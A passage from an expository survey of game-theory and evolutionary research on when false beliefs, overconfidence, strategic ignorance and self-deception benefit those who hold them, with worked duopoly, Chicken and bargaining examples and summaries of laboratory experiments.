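False beliefs do not affect the outcome of every game. If a player has a dominant action, meaning one that is best whatever the opponent does, no belief about the opponent can make her choose another. The opponent then does best by responding to that action accurately, so every biased-belief equilibrium, even a weak one, has a Nash equilibrium outcome. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma will therefore both defect, whatever they believe about each other. In a zero-sum game, false beliefs do not change either player's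 equilibrium payoff.

The result about dominant actions no longer applies when Heller and Winter add a third option to the prisoner's dilemma, withdrawing, which gives both players nothing. Defecting is then not strictly dominant, because defecting and cooperating both earn nothing against a player who withdraws. Two players can cooperate if each believes that an opponent who is about to cooperate will withdraw instead. But this bias isn't monotone, so it has the same weakness as the beliefs that supported the cartel.

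### One stubborn player and one accurate player

Heller and Winter prove that every game has an equilibrium in which one player is stubborn and the other is accurate. The stubborn player's blind belief about the opponent leads her to take the action she would choose if she moved first. The accurate player gives his best response to it.

In the duopoly, the stubborn firm believes its rival will make nothing, so it makes 6 units. The accurate firm makes 3, and they earn 18 and 9. These are the same figures as in the second row of the duopoly table, but that row isn't stable, because a firm that overrates demand by 3 still reduces its output when it expects its rival to make more. The accurate firm could exploit this by overrating demand by 2.25, which would raise its profit from 9 to about 10.1. The stubborn firm's advantage comes more from not responding to its rival than from the size of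 its mistake. It makes 6 units whatever its rival does, so the rival can't improve on 3 units and has no use for a false belief of its own.

A false belief about the opponent is nonetheless less powerful than a binding commitment, because it can only lead an agent to actions that are best against something the opponent might do. Suppose firm 2 must pay a fixed cost of 4 if it produces anything. If firm 1 could bind itself to make slightly more than 8 units, firm 2 would lose money by producing, and firm 1 would earn nearly 32 as the only producer. No belief about firm 2's output would make firm 1 produce that much, because a firm that expects no competition makes only 6 units. A large enough mistake about demand could, so how much an agent can gain from being wrong depends partly on what it is wrong about.

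### Would the mistake last?

In the second row of the duopoly table, firm 1 expects a price of 6 and gets 3, so anyone who compared its forecast with its accounts would see the error. Heller and Winter say that their theory requires players to be committed to their biases, and they do not model how the beliefs form. They suggest that people may stay biased by avoiding some sources of information, by following an ideology, or because of their personality. They also argue that learning can strengthen a bias that raises a player's payoff. This is plausible if people copy whoever earns the most, but less so if they check their own predictions.

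*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) gives a better answer by describing a false belief that passes such a check. The firm in its model is wrong about how steeply the price falls as output rises, and it estimates the rest of the demand curve from the prices it observes. With the numbers used above, suppose each extra unit lowers the price by one point, but firm 1 believes it lowers the price by half a point. Against a rival with accurate beliefs, firm 1 settles at 6 units and the rival at 3, so the price averages 3. Firm 1 concludes that the price must be 7.5 minus half of total output. This formula correctly predicts the average price firm 1 sees, and firm 1 earns its first-mover payoff of 18.

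Firm 1 can learn from its data, but only within a model that excludes the true slope. If it considered that slope possible, it could work out the real demand curve from the same kind of data and would then lose its advantage. He and Libgober show more generally that, in games where players can see what others do, a false view of the game can reliably outperform an accurate one only if it rules out something that accurate players think possible.

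He and Libgober also describe a belief that would be even harder to correct. The firm thinks that the price depends only on its own output, not its rival's. With the same numbers, it believes that the price is 6 minus half its own output, so it makes 6 units and earns 18. It could try different outputs without noticing its mistake, as long as the rival had time to adjust each time, because its formula gives exactly the price that results once the rival has responded.

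### Whether the other side responds

All of these models also depend on the other side responding to the bias. He and Libgober show that if players can never tell which kind of opponent they face, and the game never changes, a player with a false belief can't earn more than an accurate one. Both face the same behaviour from others, and the accurate player already plays the best response to it. This is why firm 1 earned 13.75 instead of 16 when its rival kept making 4 units.

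In Heller and Winter's account, it is enough for players to recognise an opponent as a different kind and learn how that kind behaves, without knowing what its false belief is. Heller and Winter find that their results also hold if players usually notice the difference but sometimes miss it.

A player can also get the same response from its rival without holding a false belief. Suppose the owner of firm 1 hires a manager with accurate beliefs and pays him according to the firm's profit plus 3 for every unit sold. He will choose the same output as a manager who overrates demand by 3 and cares only about profit. If firm 2 can see the contract, it will make 3 units against either manager.

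## Evolutionary models of which beliefs and preferences survive

If rivals can see that a manager is paid for sales, he earns his firm the same profit as one who overestimates demand, so any process that rewards profit favours both equally. Economists therefore usually use the same models to study which false beliefs and which preferences, such as spite or a liking for high sales, would survive competition.

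### The indirect evolutionary approach

In ordinary evolutionary game theory, each individual plays a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common. The economists Güth and Yaari proposed in 1992 that preferences should evolve instead, while individuals choose their own actions. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, describe the general form of this indirect evolutionary approach:

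1. Members of a large population meet at random and play a game. Each has preferences that may differ from the material payoffs.
2. Each player does what is best according to her own preferences, and play settles into a Nash equilibrium given those preferences.
3. The players receive their material payoffs.
4. Preferences whose holders earn more on average become more common. The cause might be more offspring, imitation of the successful or, for software, training that keeps whatever earns most.

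In these models, behaviour settles much faster than preferences change. A population is stable if a few newcomers with different preferences would not earn more than the residents. In Güth and Yaari's example, players know each other's preferences, and a taste for reciprocity is stable.

The two-firm market from the previous section, where the price is 12 minus total output, illustrates this. (The figures are again an original calculation.) Suppose every firm is accurate and earns 16. A few newcomers that overrate demand by 3 nearly always meet accurate firms, which recognise them and cut output, so the newcomers earn 18 and multiply. As they become common, they more often meet each other, and in those meetings they earn only 10.

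In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2006) find where such a process ends by treating the biases as moves in a second game, whose payoffs are the resulting profits. They eliminate any bias that earns less than some other bias, whatever bias the rival has, and repeat this with the remaining biases. If only one survives, the population converges to it from any starting mix that includes the whole range of biases.

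Suppose the firms' biases range from −2 to 6. Against any rival in this range, the most profitable bias lies between 1.5 and 3.5. A firm outside those limits earns less than a firm at the nearer limit, whichever rival it meets, so such firms die out. Against the remaining rivals, the most profitable bias lies between 2.125 and 2.625, and further rounds of elimination narrow the range to 2.4, the stable bias found in the previous section.

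### Why a small distortion nearly always pays

In *What to Maximize If You Must* (2002), Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel prove a much more general result. In almost every game, and for almost every kind of distortion, a player earns more with some degree of the distortion than with none, provided the other players can see it. Altruism, spite, concern for status and overconfidence all count as distortions.

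The proof separates two effects. A distortion changes the player's own action, which lowers her payoff because she no longer gives her best response. It also changes how the others act toward her. In the duopoly, a firm with a small bias b would earn 16 − b²/4 if its rival did not react, and it earns 16 + 4b/3 − 2b²/9 when the rival does. With a bias of 0.3, it loses about 0.02 in the first case and gains 0.38 in the second. Payoffs are nearly flat around the best action, so a small departure from it lowers the firm's payoff very little. The rival's reaction is roughly proportional to the bias, so for a small enough bias the gain from that reaction outweighs the loss.

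The words "almost every" exclude games in which the reaction has no such effect. In a zero-sum game, for example, the opponent's action is already the worst one for the player, so a slight change in it makes almost no difference to her. The proof also assumes that players choose from a continuous range, such as levels of output. If players have only a few possible actions and one is strictly better than the others whatever the opponent does, a slight distortion changes nobody's choice.

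The theorem's predictions are limited. A distortion can help in one direction and hurt in the other. For example, if a little altruism raises a player's payoff, a little spite will usually lower it. The theorem also gives no reason to expect false beliefs rather than unusual preferences, since the firm would gain as much from valuing sales for their own sake as from misjudging demand.

Distortions can survive even when others only sometimes see them. Heifetz and colleagues study an example in which players see each other's preferences in only some meetings, see them with noise, or must give up some payoff to signal them. Distortions persist in all three versions for almost all values of the model's parameters. Suppose that accurate firms in the duopoly recognise a biased newcomer with probability p and otherwise make their usual 4 units, and that the newcomer knows whether it has been recognised.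 Its most profitable bias is then 24p/(9 − p), which is 3 if rivals always recognise it, about 1.4 if they do so half the time, and about 0.27 if they do so one time in ten.

### Efficient outcomes or Nash equilibria

Heifetz and colleagues consider one family of distortions at a time. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) instead lets all possible preferences over the outcomes of a game compete. Heller and Mohlin (2019) report in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* that, in this setting, only efficient outcomes, meaning those with the largest total payoff, can be stable if players see each other's preferences always or often enough. If players never see each other's preferences, only Nash equilibria of the material game can be stable.

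In Chicken, the efficient outcome is for both drivers to yield and get 3 each. Suppose everyone yields only half the time and averages 2. Newcomers could behave like the residents when they meet residents, but always yield when they meet each other. They would earn 2 against residents and 3 against each other, so they would gradually take over. Heller and Mohlin trace this argument, known as the secret handshake, to a 1990 paper by Robson.

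A population in which everyone yields can be exploited, because a driver who holds against a yielding one gets 4. Certain preferences can protect it. Suppose residents are content to yield to someone who is sure to yield, but would rather crash than yield to anyone who might hold. If a resident recognises an opportunist who always holds, the resident holds too, and both get 0. Residents seldom take this loss while opportunists are rare.

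This protection disappears when preferences are hidden. Nobody can single out the opportunist, so he gets 4 from everyone he meets, and opportunists spread until half of all drivers hold. By the same result, a false belief that others cannot detect can last only if it leads to choices as good as an accurate player's.

When players observe their opponents' preferences imperfectly, stability depends on whether signals are rare or reveal little. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that a signal which fully reveals the opponent's preferences can destabilize a strict Nash equilibrium (one in which each player would lose by switching alone), even if the signal rarely appears. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that when the signal is almost uninformative, all strict Nash equilibria are stable, however often it appears.

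A likely reason is that newcomers are rare. Suppose that one person in a hundred is a newcomer, and that a signal classifies people correctly 60 per cent of the time. Only about 1.5 per cent of the people it marks as newcomers really are, so newcomers who cooperated whenever they saw the mark would nearly always be cooperating with residents. They therefore benefit more from a signal that identifies other newcomers occasionally but with certainty than from one that is always available but unreliable.

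### Mimics

Even a clear sign of someone's beliefs or preferences is no use if others can fake it. Samuelson raised this objection to the whole approach in 2001. If people treat someone better because of her preferences, selection should favour those who display the preferences without having them. In the duopoly, a firm that only appears to overrate demand by 3 still gets its rival to cut output to 3 units. It can then produce 4.5 units, its real best response, and earn 20.25, whereas a firm that truly overrates demand produces 6 and earns 18. Mimics therefore displace the firms that are really mistaken, and once rivals learn that the display is uninformative, they have no reason to cut output in response.

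The usual answer is that people reveal their feelings through signals such as tightened lips. Robson and Samuelson replied in 2011 that these signals, and their connection with feelings, also evolved. They concluded that the approach would remain incomplete until a single model covered preferences, signals and reactions to signals.

Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve alongside preferences. Each individual has a level of cognitive sophistication, and maintaining a higher level takes more resources. When two individuals of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If she succeeds, she learns his preferences and can make him believe whatever she likes about what she will do. Otherwise, each sees the other's preferences, and they play a Nash equilibrium given those preferences.

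Even when players can deceive each other, in almost all games a population can be stable only if every pair plays efficiently. If the most sophisticated type played inefficiently with its own kind, for instance, newcomers at the same level could use the secret handshake to displace it. But an efficient outcome is not always stable. When players can punish cheats, it is stable if and only if the gain from cheating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. Each level above the lowest has a ratio, the fitness given up to reach that level divided by the chance of fooling someone at the lowest level, and the effective cost of deception is the smallest of these ratios.

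In Chicken, a driver who holds course against a yielding opponent gains 1. Suppose the only level of sophistication worth acquiring lowers a driver's payoff by 0.6. If drivers at that level fool the least sophisticated half the time, they give up 1.2 per successful deception, which is more than the gain of 1, so mutual yielding is stable. If they fool them three times in four, they give up 0.8 per successful deception, and deceivers can invade.

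The model only partly answers the mimic objection, because Heller and Mohlin assume that people at the same level always read each other correctly. They describe this assumption as seemingly mild, but the secret handshake depends on it. They also assume that anyone who is good at deceiving is equally good at detecting deception. The false beliefs in the model are held by victims of deception, who lose by them.

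### Overconfidence that nobody else can see

When false beliefs benefited their holders in these models, it was because others reacted to those beliefs. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2011) presents a model in which false beliefs spread even though nobody can detect anyone else's bias.

Two individuals can each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, he gets r. If both do, they fight, each pays a cost c, and the stronger one gets r. If neither does, neither gains anything. Each has a capability that decides who would win, and claims the resource only if he thinks that he is the stronger:

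own capability + k > rival's capability + error.

The error is equally likely to be +ε or −ε, so people misjudge their rivals but not in any consistent direction. The constant k is a bias about oneself, positive for the overconfident and negative for the underconfident. Without errors, unbiased individuals would never fight each other, because the weaker one would always stay out.

The result depends on the ratio of benefit to cost:

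- If r/c is above 3/2, the only stable population is one in which everyone overrates himself by exactly ε.
- If r/c is between 1/3 and 3/2, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, and a population without bias is possible only if errors are small.
- If r/c is below 1/3, a population in which everyone underrates himself by ε is stable.

Johnson and Fowler also simulated errors that follow a bell curve. With these errors, overconfidence prevails whenever r/c is above about 0.7, and an unbiased population is stable at only one value of that ratio. If fighting harms the winner only a fifth as much as the loser, the threshold falls to about 0.45. In both versions, larger errors favour larger biases.

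The model includes the hawk-dove game, biologists' version of Chicken. A hawk always claims and has an infinitely large k, while a dove never claims and has an infinitely negative one. Moderately overconfident individuals can invade a population of hawks, doves or both, because they back away from clearly stronger rivals without giving way to weaker ones. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman 2011) simulated conflicts between states, and overconfident states came to predominate there too.

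### False beliefs or only bolder choices

The threshold of 3/2 has a simple explanation, which also shows the model's main weakness. Take someone in the overconfident population whose rival looks slightly stronger than he is, by less than ε. Half the time he is overrating the rival and is really the stronger of the two. The rival then either stays out, which gives him r, or fights and loses, which gives him r − c. The other half of the time he is underrating the rival, who fights and wins, so he gets −c. If the four combinations of errors are equally likely, claiming is worth

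(r + (r − c) − c − c)/4 = r/2 − 3c/4,

which is positive when r/c is above 3/2. (For a rival who looks stronger, equal weights if anything understate the value of claiming.)

Someone with a perfectly accurate view of his own strength could make this calculation and also claim. Johnson and Fowler's unbiased individual instead claims only if he thinks he would win a fight, however large the prize and small the cost, and overconfidence compensates for this crude rule. The model therefore doesn't contradict He and Libgober's result that a hidden false belief cannot beat accurate ones, because the accurate players in that result choose best responses.

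Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, argue that evolutionary explanations of overconfidence pay too little attention to the difference between cognitive biases and outcome biases. A cognitive bias is a distortion in how an individual represents the world, whereas an outcome bias is a departure from the behaviour that would serve it best. Outcome biases are harmful by definition, but an individual with a cognitive bias can still behave as well as possible. Selection acts on behaviour, so showing that bold behaviour is advantageous does not show that a false belief produces it. Marshall and colleagues add that cognitive biases are subjective experiences, which makes evidence about them hard to collect.

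*The subtleties of error management* makes a similar criticism of error management theory, which holds that evolved minds lean toward the less harmful mistake. It argues that existing accounts of the theory are vague about what a bias is. If the bias is only in behaviour, the theory reduces to a version of expected utility theory, the standard account of choice in which payoffs are weighted by their probabilities. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* supports this with a model in which people need only weak evidence to risk the less harmful mistake, whether or not their beliefs are distorted. Even a small difference in harm between the two mistakes has a large effect on what they choose.

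Johnson, Haselton and colleagues (2013) defend evolutionary explanations of bias in an article in the same journal issue. They argue that evolution favours survival and reproduction, not the highest average payoff in food, so a starving animal may do well to take a gamble with a lower average payoff. They therefore expect behaviour to depart from standard economic models. This is a good defence of risky behaviour, but it doesn't show that false beliefs are useful, because the starving animal can know the exact odds and still be right to gamble.

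Johnson and Fowler's better defence of false belief is that it can spare people the work of calculating. They show that their claim rule can lead people to act as if they had weighed the risks, and they suggest that selection may have favoured overconfidence because it is simpler, faster or easier to evolve. This is plausible for animals and perhaps for people in a hurry, though their model leaves out the effort of calculating. Other shortcuts, such as a taste for contests, could have the same effect. It is also disputed whether people's actual overconfidence fits the theory. Jefferson, in a paper on unrealistic optimism, argues that some of the evidence goes against the error management account.

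### Wrong models that learn

A fixed bias also can't adjust when circumstances change. Johnson and Fowler note that overconfidence that was once advantageous can become harmful if conflict becomes more damaging relative to the value of the prize. In the 2025 version of their paper, He and Libgober ask whether players who learn from data using a wrong model can succeed where players with a fixed false belief would fail. The players aren't told which of several games they face. Each player's model allows certain possibilities, and she adopts the one that best fits her results.

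In one of their examples, each player chooses one of three actions, and the table gives the percentage chance of a good result.

| Own action | Game A, other plays 1 | Game A, other plays 2 | Game A, other plays 3 | Game B, other plays 1 | Game B, other plays 2 | Game B, other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 50 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 50 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 55 | 40 |

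Accurate players work out which game they are in. When two of them meet, the best they can do is both play 2 in game A, which gives them 30, and both play 3 in game B, which gives them 40. If the games are equally common, they average 35. In game B, however, a player who could commit to action 1 would get 50, because the other's best response is action 2.

The invader has an "illusion of control", meaning it thinks that its result depends only on its own action. The firm in the previous section that ignored its rival's output made the same mistake, but this invader considers two possibilities. Actions 1, 2 and 3 succeed with chances of either 10, 30 and 20 per cent or 50, 14 and 40 per cent. These are the real chances in games A and B, respectively, when an accurate opponent gives its best response.

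In game A, the invader plays 2 and gets 30, as it expected. If it also plays 2 in game B, it gets 14 instead of 30, which fits the second possibility, so it changes its belief, plays 1 and gets 50. It then averages 40 over the two games, compared with 35 for the accurate players.

No fixed belief can be sure of beating the accurate players here. A fixed belief gives the same reply to an opponent's action in both games, so consider its reply to action 3:

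- If the reply is 1, it can get stuck with 10 in game A. It gets at most 55 in game B, so it averages at most 32.5.
- If the reply is 2, it can get stuck with 14 in game B. It gets at most 30 in game A, so it averages at most 22.
- If the reply is 3, both players can settle on action 3 in both games, and it averages 30.

He and Libgober prove that, as long as players can tell the games apart from the results, some wrong model can invade whenever accurate players get less than their first-mover payoff in at least one game. But they construct the invader so that its two possibilities match the real consequences exactly. The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not how anyone would come to hold it. The example also covers only rare invaders. If two of them meet in game B and both play 1, each gets 11.

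### Weak when rare, strong when common

A wrong model can also do better when many people hold it. In another of He and Libgober's examples, two players each invest 1 or 2 units. The return on each unit equals the players' total investment plus random noise, and the second unit costs extra. If that cost is 5.5, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Other invests 1 | Other invests 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest 1** | 2 | 3 |
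| **Invest 2** | 0.5 | 2.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so accurate players always invest 1. Suppose some players wrongly think the return on each unit is a multiple of total investment, minus 6, and estimate the multiple from their results. The true return equals total investment, so they always estimate the multiple too high.

When these mistaken players are rare, they nearly always meet accurate players. They invest 2 against the others' 1 and see a return of 3 on a total investment of 3, so they conclude that the multiple is 3. They then think that investing only 1 would earn them nothing, so they keep investing 2 and getting 0.5. Accurate players get 2 when they meet each other and 3 when they meet a mistaken player. When two mistaken players meet, they each invest 2 and get 2.5, which is still less than the 3 an accurate player gets against them.

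When the mistaken players are common, they mostly meet each other. They see a return of 4 on a total of 4 and conclude that the multiple is 2.5. This is still high enough for them to invest 2 with each other, which gets them 2.5 each. Against an accurate player, they now expect to lose more by investing 2 than by investing 1, so they invest 1 and each player gets 2. An accurate newcomer therefore earns less than the mistaken players and cannot spread.

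Mistaken players learn from their own meetings, which makes their error smaller. Accurate players can then no longer exploit them, but the mistaken players still cooperate with each other. As He and Libgober prove, the advantage cannot switch between two fixed beliefs in this way, because how each does against the other does not depend on which is more common.

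## Laboratory experiments on ignorance and self-deception

Experimenters have had volunteers play games for money to test whether people give way to an ignorant player, and whether people who could gain from ignorance choose it.

### Not knowing what an offer costs the other side

Conrads and Irlenbusch (2013), in *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining*, tested Schelling's claim that ignorance can give a bargainer an advantage. The figures below come from the 2011 version of their paper, *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*. Their 592 participants, mostly students in Cologne, each played once with an anonymous partner. A proposer offers option A or option B, and both players get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. The table gives the payoffs in euros, with the proposer's first. Each column is equally likely, and the responder always knows which one applies.

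| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | 6, 1 | 6, 5 |
| **Option B** | 4, 5 | 4, 1 |

The proposer earns more from option A in either column. If both players cared only about money, the responder would accept every offer, because €1 is better than nothing, and the proposer would not benefit from ignorance. Conrads and Irlenbusch expected that when interests conflicted, some responders would resent a proposer who knew this and reject option A, but would forgive one who did not know.

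When proposers knew the column and interests conflicted, 11 of 16 responders were willing to accept option A, compared with 15 of 16 when proposers did not know it. Informed proposers were also more cautious, and only 9 of 16 offered option A in the conflict case, compared with 15 of 16 uninformed ones. Proposers earned €5.19 on average when informed and €5.69 when uninformed, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.016), although part of it may come from informed proposers who preferred to be fair. The evidence for a difference in acceptance is weaker (p = 0.077, one-sided test).

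The result supports Schelling's conclusion better than his reasoning. In his account, the informed party gives way because only he can prevent a breakdown. But in this game, the responder always decides whether to accept the offer, whatever the proposer knows. The proposer's ignorance changes only how the responder judges the offer.

In another treatment, 95 proposers could find out the responder's payoffs at no cost by pressing a button, and the responder learned whether they had done so. Conrads and Irlenbusch expected nearly everyone to look, because a responder should think no better of deliberate ignorance than of deliberate unfairness. But 23 did not look, and all of them offered option A. When interests conflicted, 7 of 12 responders accepted option A from a proposer who had not looked, and 14 of 35 accepted it from one who had. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.326).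 However, 21 of those 35 responders said they would have accepted the same offer from a proposer who had not looked.

Refusing to look was still not the most profitable strategy. At these acceptance rates, a proposer who stays ignorant and offers option A would earn €4.75 on average, compared with €5 for one who looks and offers whichever option the responder prefers.

Ignorance helped proposers more when they had an excuse for it. In a further treatment the button failed half the time, so a responder could not tell whether an ignorant proposer had tried to look. When interests conflicted, 21 of 31 responders accepted option A from ignorant proposers, compared with 8 of 20 from informed ones. Ignorant proposers earned €5.20 on average and informed ones €4.83. When responders would never learn whether the proposer had looked, only 4 of 32 proposers chose not to look. The samples are small,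 but the results suggest that some proposers avoided the information to influence the responder, not just to spare their own conscience.

Responders had some reason to be suspicious of proposers who did not look. Of these 23 proposers, 12 said they would have offered option A even if they had known that interests conflicted. Only 3 of the 35 proposers who looked and found a conflict offered it.

Other kinds of ignorance can be a handicap. In experiments by Roth and Murnighan (1982), negotiators offered less when they knew that the other side did not know how much money there was to divide. The Cologne proposers always knew their own payoffs and were unaware only of the responder's, so the responder could not exploit their ignorance.

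### Refusing to see a demand

A bargainer can also refuse to learn what the other side has done. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, had 254 people in Copenhagen bargain in pairs over 100 points. Player A demands a share, then player B does. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what they demanded, and otherwise both get nothing. Players kept the same role for 15 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each.

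If B sees A's demand before making his, A can ask for 99, and B's best response is to ask for 1. If B commits to not looking and A knows this, A can no longer count on B to take whatever is left. Any pair of demands that adds up to 100 is then an equilibrium. Poulsen and Roos assume that players settle on 50 each, because an equal split is the obvious one. B therefore expects 50 if he refuses to look and about 1 if he looks.

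As in Chicken, the prediction reverses if A does not know that B is ignorant. A then makes the same demand whether or not B is ignorant, so B can only lose by not knowing the demand.

When A could see B's choice, at first fewer than 40 per cent of B players refused to look, but the share rose by about 3.5 percentage points a round and ended above 85 per cent. When A could not see the choice, most B players looked from the start, and an average of only 18 per cent refused. People therefore recognised useful information at once but took many rounds to recognise harmful information. They seem to have learned this largely from their earnings, since B players who had earned more after refusing were more likely to refuse again.

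The table gives average demands and earnings in points.

| | A demands | B demands | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knows that B has not looked | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| A knows that B has looked | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| B has not looked, A is unaware | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| B has looked, A is unaware | 59.9 | 43.6 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

B earned about 15 points more when A knew that B would not look at A's demand, much less than the 49 that the theory predicts. A players who knew that B would look asked for 63 on average, not the predicted 99. Higher demands were risky. In a version where B always saw the demand, about a third of B players who faced a demand of 70 asked for more than the remaining 30, which left both with nothing. When the demand was 80, 70 per cent did so. B had less to gain from ignorance because the risk of a resentful response already limited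 what A asked for. B's refusal to look did not reduce A's earnings, because the two players then tended to make equal demands, which seldom added up to more than the 100 available.

Poulsen and Roos caution that their game may be unusually easy to learn. They contrast it with a 2006 duopoly experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann, in which many firms waited to choose their output second although choosing early was always better for them. Those players also had to work out how output affected profit. Ease of learning matters because the evolutionary models assume that strategies that earn more will spread. They did spread in Poulsen and Roos's Copenhagen experiment, but the feedback was immediate and the game hardly varied.

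### Cooperating without looking at the cost

A friend who agrees to help before hearing what the favour involves seems more dependable than one who asks first. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, explain this with a model that they call the envelope game. Each round has four steps:

1. An envelope contains the size of player 1's temptation to let player 2 down. It is low with probability p and high otherwise.
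2. Player 1 chooses whether to open the envelope.
3. She cooperates or defects.
4. Player 2, who has seen both choices, ends the relationship or continues it. If he continues, there is another round with probability w.

Player 1 gets a payoff of a each time she cooperates. If she defects, she gets a larger payoff, either c_low or c_high, and harms player 2. The harm is large enough that player 2 would rather have no relationship than one with a partner who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

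Suppose that he leaves if she either opens the envelope or defects. By always cooperating without looking, she expects a/(1 − w) in all. If she looks, the relationship is over, so she may as well defect whatever she finds. Cooperating without looking is therefore an equilibrium if

a/(1 − w) ≥ p × c_low + (1 − p) × c_high.

If he doesn't mind her looking and leaves only when she defects, the condition for steady cooperation is stricter:

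a/(1 − w) ≥ c_high.

If she looks at the size of the temptation before deciding, the relationship has to be worth more to her than the largest temptation, because she will know when she faces it. If she never looks, it only has to be worth more than the average temptation.

For example, suppose a is 1 and w is 0.8, so that the relationship is worth 5 to her. The temptation is 2 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2, an average of 3.6. She is reliable if she never looks, but if she looks she will defect whenever she finds a 10. She has no false belief, since she knows the odds. By not looking, she gives up a rare large gain but keeps a partner who would otherwise leave.

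The model also has an equilibrium in which one player always defects and the other always leaves, so it shows that this kind of trust can last but not that it will arise. When Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, some populations settled on cooperating without looking and others on defecting. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) applies the same idea to people who deal with each other only once.

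The experimental support is mixed. In *To know or not to know?*, Capraro and Kuilder (2015) used 1,088 online participants to test whether people distrust those who look at the payoffs before choosing. Decision makers chose between 20 cents for each player and a selfish option that paid them 30 cents and the other person 10. Some knew only which option was fair and which favoured themselves, but could ask for the exact amounts. Observers, who earned money for guessing correctly, predicted that 73.8 per cent of those who asked would choose selfishly. In fact 50.9 per cent did, which was not significantly different from the rate among people who were told the amounts without asking.

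Observers guessed accurately in every other condition, so their mistake was specific to people who looked. This supports the idea that looking arouses suspicion, but not that the suspicion is justified. The experiment is also a loose test of the envelope game, because participants who did not look already knew that selfishness would benefit them, and the observers had no relationship to end. Only about one person in ten declined to look, too few to show whether not looking earns trust.

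Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, used a setup closer to the model. One player could pay to help someone, and could first check how much it would cost. A second player then decided how much money to entrust to the first, the experimenters tripled it, and the first chose how much to return. Helpers checked the cost less often when the second player could see whether they did, and those who had not checked were more trustworthy, returning more of the money.

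FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry on that study in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat it, by Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024, and records it as failed. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, ran a larger version with preregistered hypotheses and 1,306 pairs in each of five experiments. They again found that not checking the cost was a sign of a trustworthy helper. But they found only mixed evidence that observers trusted such helpers more, and the model depends on that response, because without it a helper gains nothing by not checking. The pattern also did not extend to people who paid to punish a cheat.

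### Believing one's own sales pitch

None of these players had to believe anything false. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people often deceive themselves because believing a falsehood makes them better at persuading others of it. Unlike a conscious liar, a sincere speaker doesn't have to keep track of the truth or risk giving himself away through nerves or hesitation, and others are likely to punish him less if they find out he was wrong.

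In the duopoly, a firm's false belief works as a commitment, so even a rival that knows the belief is false gives way. A self-deceiver's false belief instead makes his bluff more convincing, so it helps him only if his audience notices his confidence but does not realize it is unfounded.

Schwardmann and van der Weele tested the proposal that people deceive themselves to better deceive others in *Deception and self-deception* (2019), which reports two experiments with 688 people. Participants first took a demanding mental test. Half of them then learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before those meetings, all participants privately estimated their own performance. Those who knew about the money were significantly more overconfident than the rest.

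Schwardmann and van der Weele also tested whether confidence helped participants persuade others. They gave participants feedback that was only partly reliable, so some became more confident than others of equal ability by luck. The luckier ones were more persuasive in the meetings. This is better evidence than a simple correlation between confidence and success, which could arise because able people are both more confident and more convincing.

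*Strategically delusional* (2020), by Solda, Ke, Page and von Hippel, reports a similar effect. Participants who expected to persuade others overestimated their test performance more and, when they could choose their feedback, sought it from sources likely to be favorable. This supports the finding, although von Hippel was one of the proposal's originators.

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) is a field study of international debating competitions, where the organisers randomly assign each team a side to argue. Debaters shifted toward their assigned side, both in their beliefs about relevant facts and in their confidence that the position was right. People assigned to one side of a simulated lawsuit in experiments show a similar shift. The effects among debaters were smaller than in laboratory studies but persisted after an hour of hearing the opposing arguments.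 Because the sides were assigned at random, the debaters' earlier opinions can't explain the difference. But debaters may come to believe their side simply because they have spent their preparation time collecting arguments for it, whether or not the belief helps them persuade anyone.

A common objection to von Hippel and Trivers is that liars seldom need self-deception to be believed. A 2006 review by Bond and DePaulo found that people distinguished lies from truths only about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. If listeners are that easy to fool, a person who lies knowingly can gain as much as a self-deceiver and still act on the truth when it matters. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that most such studies use strangers, trivial lies and no chance to ask questions, all of which favour the liar. They are probably right that an acquaintance who can ask questions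 detects lies better, but the experiments on persuasion do not measure how much better, which determines whether the benefits of self-deception outweigh its drawbacks.

### Small stakes, announced ignorance and reported beliefs

The sums in these experiments are small, which could make ignorance look more valuable than it would be at higher stakes. A Cologne responder who resented an unfair offer could reject it by giving up only €1. If people are less willing to act on resentment when it costs them a month's pay, an informed proposer would get her way nearly as often as an ignorant one, and ignorance would lose most of its value.

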